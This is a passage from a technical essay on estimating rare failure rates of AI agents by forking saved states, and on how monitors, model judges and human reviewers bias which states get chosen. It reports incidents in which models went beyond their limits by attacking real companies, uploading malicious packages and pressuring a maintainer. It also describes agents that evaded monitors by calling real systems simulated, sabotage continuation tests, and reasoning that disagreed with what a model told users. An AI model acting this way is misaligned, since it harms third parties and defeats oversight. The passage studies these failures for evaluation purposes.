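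Weighted forks also let the evaluator change the definition of failure later and add up the same weights again, because every continuation comes from the unmodified model. When Liu and colleagues loosened their definition of toxicity, their estimates from old samples were within about 14% of the reference, and most were much closer. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low. All these tests used single responses, where the saved state is just the text so far. Splitting an agent run also requires copying its sandbox each time.

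### Levels and adaptive thresholds

Multilevel splitting is a similar method that uses a series of increasing score thresholds instead of bins. Suppose 10% of 100 natural runs reach a suspicion score of 3. The evaluator makes 100 forks from the states where those runs first reached 3, and 10% of the forks reach 6. The evaluator then makes 100 forks from the states where 6 was first reached, and 10% of them reach 9. Of 100 forks from the states where 9 was first reached, 20% fail. The estimate of p is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000, from 100 natural runs and 300 forks. Whether a run has just reached a threshold for the first time depends only on its past, so choosing these states uses no hindsight.

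The multiplication assumes that every run that fails passes all the score levels. If an agent deleted the test while its score was still at 1, the estimate would miss that failure. The evaluator can prevent this by defining the score as the maximum from the moment a failure occurs, which has the same effect as setting V to 1 in the stopping-rule formula. The run then passes all the remaining levels at once.

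It is hard to know in advance where to put the levels. If they are too far apart, no fork reaches the next one. Adaptive multilevel splitting therefore lets the runs determine the levels. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, describe a version that would work as follows with 100 runs:

1. Let all the runs finish and note the highest score that each one reached.
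2. Set the level at the tenth-lowest of these high scores, and retire every run that never got above it.
3. Replace each retired run with a fork of a randomly chosen survivor, starting from the first step at which the survivor's score exceeded the level.
4. Multiply the weight of the current runs by the share that survived, usually 0.9, and repeat from step 2 with the new set of runs until the level passes the top of the scale.

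The estimate of p is the total weight of the runs that end in failure. Bréhier and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any score and any number of runs, even though the method ranks finished runs by their highest scores. The ranking introduces no bias because the method retires the runs whose scores never exceeded the level and uses only the fact that the survivors' scores did. The fork starts at the survivor's first step above the level, and nothing the survivor did after that step influenced its selection. In effect, the score takes the place of time, and each decision uses only what happened up to the current level. Forking the survivors from their highest-scoring steps would reintroduce selection with hindsight.

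The proof depends on details that are easy to get wrong, especially when several runs have the same highest score. Bréhier and colleagues tried a version that always retired a fixed number of runs, even if others had tied with them. For an event with a probability of 1.2 in 10 billion, its average estimate was almost a hundred times too low. For a more common event, with a probability of 3.6 in 10,000, the estimate was about half the true value. Ties were fairly common in the simulation they chose, and an agent monitor that gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10 would produce them much more often. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) breaks ties by attaching a random number to each sample, so that a fixed share always survives. The rest of the procedure then has to use the same ordering.

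Other adaptive methods accept a small bias. Wang and colleagues set each threshold so that about a tenth of the samples pass, and count this as a conditional probability of 10%. But the same samples both set the threshold and are counted as passing it, so the true probability of passing varies with them. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting bias is inversely proportional to the number of samples per level, and that it isn't guaranteed to go in a particular direction. For example, suppose there are no ties and the next stage samples perfectly from everything that passes. If the threshold is the tenth-best of 100 scores, and runs at or above it pass, the estimate is 11% too high on average for each level. If the threshold is the eleventh-best score, and only runs strictly above it pass, the bias is zero. The difference between these two rules is negligible with the 20,000 or more samples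 per level that Wang and colleagues used, but few evaluators can afford that many agent runs.

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound that holds even if the evaluator stops early. The bound is loose, since at 95% confidence it only rules out estimates more than 20 times too high. It does not rule out estimates that are too low, which are the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

Adaptive splitting loses its exact guarantee if its continuations don't come from the real process. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies it to the internal activity of small language models to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token is a particular rare one. Parulekar and Liu generate new patterns of activity from a distribution fitted to real ones. The idealised method is unbiased for the fitted distribution, but the fit may be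 wrong, and some generated patterns may not correspond to any possible text. They trace some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit in the extremes of the distribution. An evaluator who forks agents from invented or edited states takes a similar risk.

An exactly unbiased method can look biased in practice. Bréhier and colleagues ran adaptive splitting with three different scores on the same problem. The three averages must agree in the long run, but with too few repetitions their confidence intervals did not overlap. Most repetitions gave low estimates and a few gave very large ones, so the average and its apparent uncertainty were both too small until a very large one appeared. In the hardest case, six million repetitions were not enough. Comparing scores is still useful. If an evaluator splits runs with two different monitors and the estimates of p disagree by more than their stated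 errors, at least one estimate needs more runs or contains a mistake.

Finished runs, including their endings, can be used without biasing the estimate by selecting them with an explicit formula and then weighting them to correct for the selection. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) take a finished text, cut it at some point, let the model write a new ending, and then accept or reject the result using a formula that favours unusual texts. One of their aims was to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Although the selection takes each text's ending into account, the formula specifies how strongly it favours each text, up to a constant that they estimate from the samples, so they can calculate the weights. A reviewer who picks interesting transcripts by feel has no such formula, so their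 selection can't be corrected this way.

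## What monitors, model judges and people pick

The average over forks can be too high or too low, depending on why someone chose the states. Common reasons are alarming words in the agent's reasoning, a severe action, similarity to a known incident, visible errors, and a reviewer's interest.

### Alarming words in the agent's reasoning

Most current agents write out some reasoning before they act, and many monitors read it and flag states based on it. If an agent writes that a server probably belongs to a real company but that it will carry on anyway, V is likely to be high at that point, so the failure rate in forks from such states will usually be higher than the overall rate. Monitors will also flag some agents that mention a harmful option only to reject it, which lowers the average V of the flagged states a little. Flagging on reasoning misses agents that do harm without mentioning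 it and agents whose reasoning makes the harm sound acceptable.

Anthropic tried several monitors on the transcripts of three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The monitors flagged very different shares of the models' actions:

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Unreleased research model |
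|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | about 1% | about 50% during the attack | enough to catch the incident |
| Offline monitor without the agent's reasoning | about 50% | – | would probably miss the incident |
| Auto mode, an action filter in the coding tool Claude Code | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Cyber classifiers, which detect hacking | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |

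The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation, which led the monitor, itself a language model, to judge the activity permitted. The research model, by contrast, wrote about the harm it was causing, and the monitor flagged only that part of the transcript.

A pool of states flagged by this monitor would therefore overrepresent agents that admit to causing harm, which may be the less dangerous ones. When Anthropic recreated the hacking exercises in simulation, Mythos 5 never took a severely harmful action while describing both the systems and the people around it as real. If agents mostly do harm after deciding that nothing is real, a monitor that does not flag harm when the agent holds this belief will miss the states with the highest V.

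For example, suppose 100 runs reach a dangerous state. In 50 of them the agent voices doubts and V is 60%, and in the other 50 it explains the danger away and V is 90%. The monitor flags 40 of the doubting agents and 5 of the confident ones. Forks from the flagged states will fail 63% of the time, compared with 75% for all 100 dangerous states, and the flagged runs will contain only 38% of the failures. The 63% underestimates how often agents fail in dangerous states, but it overestimates p because it is still far above the failure rate of ordinary runs.

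An evaluator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning, and fork states that either version flags. This would have caught both Mythos 5 and the research model. But these transcripts all come from known incidents, so the percentages don't measure how often the same monitors flag harmless runs.

### The severity of the action

Other monitors react to what the agent does, such as deleting a database or logging in with a stolen password. Their flags tend to come late, because by the time an agent does something severe, the failure has usually happened or is about to. V is then close to 1 and nearly all forks from the flagged state will fail, so the average greatly overestimates p. The pool also leaves out failures made up of many small steps, none of which looks serious, and failures to act, such as never running the tests.

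Severity also depends on what the agent has permission to do. In a hacking exercise, breaking into the assigned machine is the task. The cyber classifiers in the table flagged many turns from before the models had reached the public internet. Forks from those turns would mostly start at ordinary moments of the exercise, so they would probably fail at close to the usual rate for such exercises. Auto mode has instructions to allow normal exercise activity. Anthropic suggests that this is why it blocked so few of the research model's actions, since that attack looked unusually like a regular exercise. The company doesn't use either tool in its cybersecurity tests because both flag too much.

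People also disagree about severity. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyses 20,574 real coding sessions, two people labelled the same episodes. They agreed on 78% of labels overall, but on only 71% for the severity of the damage and 65% for its cause. Language models agreed with each other slightly less often on both severity and cause. If an evaluator forks only "severe" cases, the pool will depend partly on who labelled them.

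### Likeness to known incidents

After an incident, evaluators tend to look for more of the same. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the three incidents. This suggests they would catch a repeat, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of failure, because the company built the monitors to detect this one.

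Anthropic's first search for further incidents, in July 2026, had a related problem because the AI agents it used to save time missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. Staff found the missed set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems.

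A better judge of suspicious behaviour would not have helped, because these transcripts were never in the pool. In forking terms, every state in them had a selection probability of zero. The mistake was discovered only because people assembled the transcripts again for a different purpose.

The later search, described earlier, covered 481 million transcripts and found only the four known incidents. The transcripts included training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The search's first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed only 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) on to Claude.

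This is a sensible way to look for more incidents of the same kind. However, an agent that tampered with its own grading inside a sealed sandbox might leave no such sign, and the other 472 million transcripts did not get a second review. The search may also have missed some internet incidents, despite its size. It found the four known cases again, which is some evidence that it works, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The company also already knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

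Forks from states that resemble known incidents will usually overstate how often that kind of failure happens, and they can understate other kinds. The bias may also change over time. If developers train new models to avoid the known incidents, V will probably fall fastest in states that resemble them. The average V over flagged states would then fall more than the agent's overall failure rate.

### Visible errors

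Error messages and failing tests are popular flags because they are easy to search for. They over-select both ordinary debugging, where V is often low, and runs that have already gone wrong, where V is high. They also miss failures that produce no error. Selecting on them can therefore move the average in either direction.

Shen and colleagues provide the best evidence on how visible mistakes relate to V. They used forks to test whether the agent's prospects got worse at the step a judge calls the first mistake. A failure in their study is a bug the agent did not fix, so the results are about competence, not misconduct. The figures below are values of V, which they define as the chance of success.

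Their main agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each and solved 68% of them on average. They took failed runs only from the 21 tasks that it had solved between two and six times, because on any other task nearly all forks would succeed or nearly all would fail. Before comparing the replayed outputs with the log, they masked values that differ harmlessly between runs, such as timestamps and temporary file names. Even so, only 70 of 94 runs (74%) replayed exactly. The others printed values such as random tokens, which change every time.

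Dropping runs that can't be replayed is also a form of selection. Replay worked for 18 of 20 runs that had hit the step limit, but for only 12 of 20 longer runs in which the agent had submitted an answer. Shen and colleagues replaced dropped runs with others of the same type. An evaluator who instead forks whatever can be restored will get a different mix of runs from the one in the log.

This left 47 failed runs, from which the researchers made 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run. Four model judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3, all from OpenAI) read each whole run and named the earliest mistake, or answered that there was none. For each step a judge named, the researchers made at least 16 forks from just before the step and 16 from just after it.

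The chance of success did not drop at 64 of the 95 distinct steps tested, dropped by less than 20 percentage points at 27, and dropped by more at only 4. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the decisive step, defined as the step with the largest drop in a run.

In the matplotlib run described earlier, the agent went wrong at step 6, but three judges chose step 17, where it first wrote out the wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 chose step 49, a test run that passed. Across all 47 runs, the agent only read something in 81% of decisive steps and made an edit in 6%, while 31% of the judges' labels fell on edits. The judges looked for evidence of a mistake, which tends to appear when the agent acts on a wrong idea it formed earlier.

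Of the 162 labels, 43 came after what Shen and colleagues call the point of no return, from which the chance of success stays below 15%, so forks from these states will rarely succeed. Another 67 labels came before the decisive drop in that chance, often at steps that looked like mistakes but had done no harm. Half of o3's labels were past the point of no return, compared with 7 of 46 for GPT-6 Astra. Two evaluators who fork the same failed runs but use different judges to choose the states could therefore get quite different failure rates for the same agent.

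The figure of 7 in 188 probably understates how well the judges did. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, so there was no single mistake to find. The forks are also imprecise, since in simulated repetitions the full procedure found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time.

The result for the 95 labelled steps is more direct but also has limits. With 16 forks on each side, the standard error of a drop can be as large as 18 points, so a moderate drop at any one step could be missed. Some steps also came so late that the agent had hardly any chance of success left to lose. The overall pattern did hold for a second, weaker agent, whose chance of success did not drop at 63% of the labels tested.

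The judges also read ten successful runs without being told that these had succeeded. The newest judges, the two GPT-6 models, each reported a mistake in eight of them, GPT-5.5 in four and o3 in three. With only ten runs, the 95% interval for each GPT-6 judge's rate is wide, from 49% to 94%. The two GPT-6 judges also gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 runs, so they don't independently confirm each other. GPT-5.5 and o3 raised fewer false alarms, but they found no mistake in 11 and 13 of the 47 failed runs, respectively, compared with one for each GPT-6 judge.

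A human annotator with a software background read 30 of the failed runs and the same ten successful ones. The annotator reported a mistake in only one successful run and found none in 7 of the failed runs. The researchers could test ten of the annotator's labels, and the chance of success did not drop at five of them. That may be better than the judges' 64 out of 95, but ten labels are too few to tell. With only one annotator, the researchers also can't measure how much people differ.

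Claude Opus 5.5 worked from the same pages as the annotator. It flagged none of the successful runs, but the chance of success did not drop at 9 of its 12 tested labels. So a judge that avoids flagging successful runs can still be poor at finding where failed runs went wrong.

Monitors can also read a model's internal activity instead of its text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from this activity whether a model's answer to a hard mathematics problem would be correct. They used repeated continuations to sort the wrong answers by type of failure. With the larger of their two models, the probe missed 81% of the cases in which a single step had made a correct answer almost unreachable, compared with 47% of those in which the model could still have succeeded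 from every point they tested.

Among wrong answers, a pool flagged by this probe would contain too many states that came close to a right answer and too few that had little chance of one. It would therefore make the typical failed state look more recoverable than it was. Another probe that read the same internal activity but was trained differently had the opposite tendency, so the type of monitor alone is a poor guide to the direction of the bias.

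### A reviewer's interest

UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covered 6,390 transcripts of cybersecurity tasks, many of them as long as a novel. Reviewers can't read that much, so they will search and skim the transcripts and stop at whatever looks interesting.

Sometimes people pick transcripts to find striking examples. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes running its models in simulated workplaces, reading the transcripts by hand, and presenting those with compelling evidence of harmful behaviour as case studies. This is a good way to show that a behaviour exists. But nearly all the original runs in such a collection will have failed, because they were chosen for failing, and forks from their turning points have the hindsight problems described earlier.

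Reviewers who choose states by interest tend to favour failures that are new, dramatic and easy to explain. After ten examples of an agent faking a test result, a reviewer may not save the eleventh, even if this is the agent's most common failure. The number of examples in the collection is then a poor guide to how often the failure occurs. V is probably still high in most of the chosen states, so their average V will usually be above p, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing what the reviewer passed over.

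Reviewers also miss misconduct that they are looking for. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions with misleading conclusions. Each of 25 auditors received complete records of one or more experiments and knew that about half of the records contained sabotage. They had 90 minutes of working time per record and could use AI models and rerun the code.

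In 104 audits, the human auditors were barely better than chance at telling sabotaged experiments from honest ones. When a random audit of a sabotaged experiment is paired with a random audit of an honest one, the sabotaged one has the higher suspicion rating 59% of the time, with a 95% interval of 37% to 77% that includes chance. The two best AI models scored 73% and 74%, though their lead over the humans is also uncertain. The human auditors fully identified a planted flaw in only 17% of the cases where they could have found one. They all missed 16 of the 33 flaws, and only two flaws were at least partly recognised by everyone who encountered them.

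These flags would make a poor pool, but they would not bias the average much. At one threshold, auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the honest ones. If 1% of real research were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the flagged records would be, which is not far from the true rate. This follows from the bias formula, because a flag that is only weakly related to failure has a small covariance with it. The flags would also save evaluators little work, since failures would be only 1.6 times as common in the flagged pool as in a random sample, and the pool would miss about half of the sabotage. However, one person planned all the sabotage, so detection rates for sabotage by AI agents could be quite different.

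Agreement between reviewers depends largely on how narrow the question is. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators judged whether individual actions by computer-using agents served the task. Their kappa was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But another annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on empty parts of the screen, which probably made the job easier.

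Agreement was much lower in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), where people answered questions about persuasion, deception and coercion between agents. On the 53 transcripts that two people rated, they agreed on 68% of the yes-or-no answers, with a kappa of 0.27. When they judged whether an automatic scorer's findings were correct, they agreed 76% of the time, but kappa was 0.14. Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement if most answers are the same, so 0.14 overstates their disagreement. Some disagreements with the scorer were about definitions, such as whether offering a concession after a proposal is rejected counts as changing the proposal.

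Forking also requires reviewers to agree on the step. *BenchTrace* (2026) compared two somewhat older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as annotators of failed agent runs. It counted a match if the ranges of steps they marked overlapped by at least half. By this lenient standard, their agreement score, which would be 1 if every marked failure had a match, ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across six kinds of task. Two reviewers who save the same run as an example of the same failure may still fork it from different states with very different values of V.

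Some failures are hard to recognise from a transcript. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), annotators working from the transcript alone judged whether each conversation contained a visible failure, an invisible one, both or neither. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.62 overall, but only 0.46 for invisible failures. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) told its three annotators to judge 200 coding runs only by what the log showed. This is a reasonable rule for consistent labels, but it means that reviewers cannot flag misconduct that left no trace in the log.

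## Rates from chosen states compared with rates from whole runs

Evaluators have sometimes run the same model both from the start of a task and from a state they chose. The two failure rates can differ widely, partly because of which states were chosen and partly because the tests counted different things as failures.

### Sabotage that models continue but do not start

AI companies increasingly use their own models for safety research, and a model that secretly sabotaged this work could make later models more dangerous. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, UK AISI tested four Claude models for such sabotage in two ways.

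In the unprompted test, the model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and worked through a whole task by itself. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work would threaten the model's own continued operation. Language models graded the transcripts, and the people who reviewed the results found no sabotage by any of the models. They attributed the few flagged cases to grading errors.

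The continuation test starts much later, partway through a transcript of a research agent sabotaging its work. A separate model wrote these realistic transcripts, and UK AISI cut them off at various points. The tested model received the shortened transcript as its own history and could either report and correct the problem or actively continue the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

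Mythos Preview therefore has a rate of 0% from whole runs and 7% from chosen states. These results are compatible, because the 7% is only one of the two numbers needed for an overall rate:

share of runs in which the model starts sabotage and carries on = share of runs that reach such a state × share of those that carry on.

If Mythos Preview reached such states by itself in one run out of 1,000, and then carried on 7% of the time, it would do both in 7 runs out of 100,000. If it never reached them by itself, the rate would be zero. The continuation test supplies the history in advance, so it can't measure how often the model would produce such a history.

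The unprompted test limits how often runs could reach these states by themselves. If each scenario was run once, finding no sabotage in 297 runs would rule out rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence, for tasks like these. A run that reached one of these states by itself would already contain the beginnings of sabotage, which the graders would probably have noticed. So at most about 1% of runs would reach such a state, and at most about 0.07% would reach one and continue the sabotage. If starting sabotage counts as a failure, V is already 1 in these states under the earlier convention, and the 7% is the share of failures that would get worse.

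Even the 7% might not apply to sabotage that Mythos Preview started itself. V(h) is well defined for any history, whatever its source, but the 7% is an average over another model's histories, cut at points UK AISI chose. Mythos Preview's own path into sabotage, if it has one, could lead to quite different states. The models' ranking by overall sabotage could also change. If Opus 4.6 reached such states ten times as often as Mythos Preview, it would sabotage more research overall, even though it continues sabotage from them less than half as often.

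UK AISI calls the continuation results less direct evidence than the unprompted ones, because models may never encounter such contexts in the real world. It ran the test anyway for two reasons. When several models work on the same project, one may inherit another's sabotaged work, and the 7% rate is then closer to the rate a company needs to know. Models that continue sabotage might also be more likely to start it in situations the unprompted test does not cover, though UK AISI says this relationship is unclear.

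An unprompted rate of zero does not rule out a tendency to sabotage. UK AISI had also found no sabotage in an earlier round with Opus 4.5 Preview, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that a model inclined to sabotage might still pass, because it might act only when confident of not being caught, or wait for some other trigger. If so, the whole runs don't include the dangerous states, and more runs of the same kind would not help.

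In the continuation test, Mythos Preview's reasoning disagreed with its output to the user in 65% of the cases where the supplied history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model then carried on, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These cases are a small part of the chosen states, so the 65% rate doesn't measure how often Mythos Preview misleads its users.

### Three rates from one incident

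The agents in the July 2026 incident at UK AISI had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data, and they had real internet access for downloading tools. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). This is the first of three different rates for Mythos 5 that came from the incident. The only other affected run was one of 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

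The 21% comes from whole runs, but it still depends on the conditions of those runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, misconfigured instructions in some runs led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. Earlier runs also influenced later ones. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The usual 95% interval for 9 out of 43 is 11% to 35%, but it assumes independent runs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

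In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, resumed this run from just before the submission. Long runs exceed what a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. The researchers compacted the history at this point and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. Up to 16 further edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated the results of its actions.

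The researchers ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no edits to 16. The edits did not reduce the attacks, and Mythos 5 continued attacking in every sample even with all 16. When the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

A result of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%, but V was clearly high at this point. The rate for whole runs is lower because few runs got that far. If only one of the 43 runs reached this point, and almost every continuation from there attacks, the rate for this kind of attack is about 1 in 43, or 2%. The researchers chose the state with hindsight, which would normally make this estimate too low. But with V close to 1, few runs could have reached the same state without going on to attack, so the error is small. The greater problem is that one event in 43 runs is compatible with a true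 rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 12%.

To check whether the behaviour was an isolated case, Järviniemi and colleagues also had an automated pipeline write 100 new scenarios. Each gave the model a cybersecurity task with a specified target and tested whether it would attack outsiders instead. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

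These scenarios cover far more situations than the incident did, but they don't give a rate for whole runs either. Each one begins with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the model starts after the obvious approaches have failed. Such summaries are normal in long tasks, but a run that solves its task early never reaches that point, so the 60% rate doesn't include those runs.

The three rates for Mythos 5 also count different outcomes:

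| Starting point | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the original task | Any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 21% (9 of 43 runs) |
| Edited summary from just before the malicious submission | Carrying out, attempting or preparing a harmful action against the maintainer | 100% (25 of 25 samples with 16 edits) |
| New scenarios, after a summary of failed attempts | Attempting to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% of samples |

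The outcome in the last row is narrower than the one in the first, yet its rate is almost three times as high. If the new scenarios had counted any unsanctioned action, as the first row does, the gap would probably be even wider.

The ratio between models may carry over better than the rates themselves. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in the original runs, and attempted delivery about nine times as often in the new scenarios. But GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in only one original run, so the similarity between the ratios could easily be a coincidence.

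Rates in the new scenarios also depend on how hard an attack is. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not go through with an attack, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The other models' reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's rate of zero might therefore rise if the scenarios made attacking easier. Opus 4.8's 8% rate may be too low, because 153 of its 200 samples reached a text-length limit before the test ended.

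### Resuming Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic resampled its own incidents from several points, including two early in the long run by Mythos 5. At action 58, the model was exploring the infrastructure it could reach and had not yet done anything harmful. At action 67, it was about to commit to uploading a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Anthropic let the model continue for five turns from each point, with added evidence that the internet was real, added evidence that it was simulated, or no added evidence. The model acted outside its sandbox in roughly 74–89% of continuations from action 58 and about 45% from action 67, and the evidence made little difference.

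The state that looks more alarming had the lower rate, partly because the measure, acting outside the sandbox, includes steps much milder than uploading malware. In another experiment, Anthropic let Mythos 5 take only one turn from action 67, and it proceeded with its plan about 77% of the time. The same model can therefore have a rate of 45% or 77% from the same state, depending on which actions are counted and how long the continuation lasts.

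Anthropic also gave these decision points to other models and compared the results with those from whole runs in a simulated hacking exercise based on the recent incidents. The table shows how often five of the models proceeded on the next turn from two decision points, and how often they took at least one severely harmful action in the exercise.

| Model | Proceeded from Mythos 5's decision point | Proceeded from the research model's decision point | Severely harmful action in a whole simulated run |
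|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | about 77% | about 62% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | about 20% | about 75% | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 15% | about 25% | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 0% | nearly 100% | 31% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0% | about 75% | 12% |

In the whole runs, only Sonnet 5 had a lower rate than Opus 5, but an evaluator who had only the second decision point would conclude that Opus 5 is the most dangerous of these models. The first decision point happens to put these five models in nearly the same order as the whole runs, but it misorders others. Most of the older models proceeded from it 33–47% of the time, more often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, but Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had lower rates in the whole runs (21–27%).

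Anthropic warns that the one-turn results may not reliably indicate what the newer models would do, because those models were continuing another model's actions. It recommends testing them from scratch over many turns, as in the simulated exercise. But the rates from that exercise are not typical of ordinary use either. The automated auditor running it actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions occur in practice. Starting at the beginning removes the bias from choosing a state within a run, but the choice of task still affects the rate.

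### Whether an agent gets more chances to stop

Anthropic's research model called off its attack again in only 5.5% of continuations. Each continuation started where the model had recognised a real company's name and lasted at most ten actions, so the result doesn't show how long the attacks it didn't call off would have continued.

If each further ten actions brought another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, 43% of the forks would have stopped after 100 actions and 94% after 500. Now suppose instead that the outcome depends on how the model first interprets the company's name. In 5.5% of forks it accepts that the company is real and stops, and in the rest it decides that the name is part of the exercise and never reconsiders. Only 5.5% would then have stopped after 500 actions. Both assumptions fit the observed result, so that result alone can't establish how many forks would still be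 attacking after 500 actions.

Anthropic says it is unsure which possibility is more likely, but other parts of its investigation give some reason to doubt full independence. When Anthropic inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 of the task's scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last in its context, but only 40% if three of the model's own turns followed. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. An agent that has just continued may therefore be more likely to continue again.

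The chance of stopping is also probably not constant, because it depends on what the agent sees. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, none of the forks stopped. A fork that kept seeing clear signs of a real company might become more likely to stop, while one that moved on to an anonymous server might have no chance of stopping.

An evaluator could investigate this by running the forks longer. Among those that have not stopped after ten actions, the share that stops in the next ten would stay near 5.5% if the chances were independent and equal, and would fall if the forks had settled into different explanations. Making more forks of only ten actions would measure the 5.5% more precisely but would not distinguish between these two cases. To estimate V, the evaluator would need to run forks to the end of the task, or at least until the harm has happened or become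 impossible.

### Chosen states as evidence about causes

The best argument for forking chosen states is that they can show why an agent fails. The 9 failures in 43 runs don't reveal whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, because nobody had forbidden it, or because it had already started. An evaluator can test such explanations by changing one thing in a saved state and comparing the forks:

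effect of the change at h = V(h with the change) − V(h).

Selection does not bias a comparison between forks of a chosen state with and without a change. Both groups start from the same state, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the change. The evaluator doesn't need to know how often natural runs reach that state.

Anthropic forked the transcript of an incident in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In forks of the unmodified transcript, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business left the rate at about 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted lowered it to about 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading of pages and data. A firm note from the operator lowered it to zero. The model had already identified the company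 as real, and its behavior depended on whether it judged that it had permission.

The cause was different for Mythos 5. At action 67, adding evidence that the system was real raised the share of forks in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its behaviour hardly changed. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those forks it then looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did. With about four edits to the summary, the model more often than not answered, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking. Separating these explanations using whole runs would have required a very large number of incidents.

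The measured effect still applies only to the state where the evaluator measured it. A warning that works just before an upload may do nothing a hundred steps earlier. The momentum effect is a measured example, since the same reminder prevented far fewer attacks when it came three turns earlier. A similar pattern across several incidents, which Anthropic found, is better evidence that an effect is general than more forks from one incident.

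States with a V close to 0 or 1 are also poor places to look for causes. Mythos 5 continued its attack in every sample with 16 edits just before the submission, when it had already put a lot of work into the plan. The same information might have prevented some attacks if the model had received it before making the plan. Evaluators would do better to look for such effects by forking earlier states, where the outcome is still uncertain.

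The change itself can have side effects. When Anthropic started the research model's reasoning with a sentence saying that the environment was real, the model stopped in every fork, compared with 5.5% of forks without added text. A neutral sentence in the same place also raised the rate, to 14%. The neutral sentence is the better comparison because it shows how much of the difference came from adding any text at all.

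Anthropic has most confidence in comparisons between conditions and advises more caution with absolute rates, because an automatic grader that is too strict or too lenient will often be so in both conditions. It also notes that some misbehaviour in the forks may just continue harmful behaviour from earlier in the transcript. UK AISI's incident consisted of a few events under very specific conditions, and the institute says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues note that all their evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises.

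### Starting from ordinary conversations
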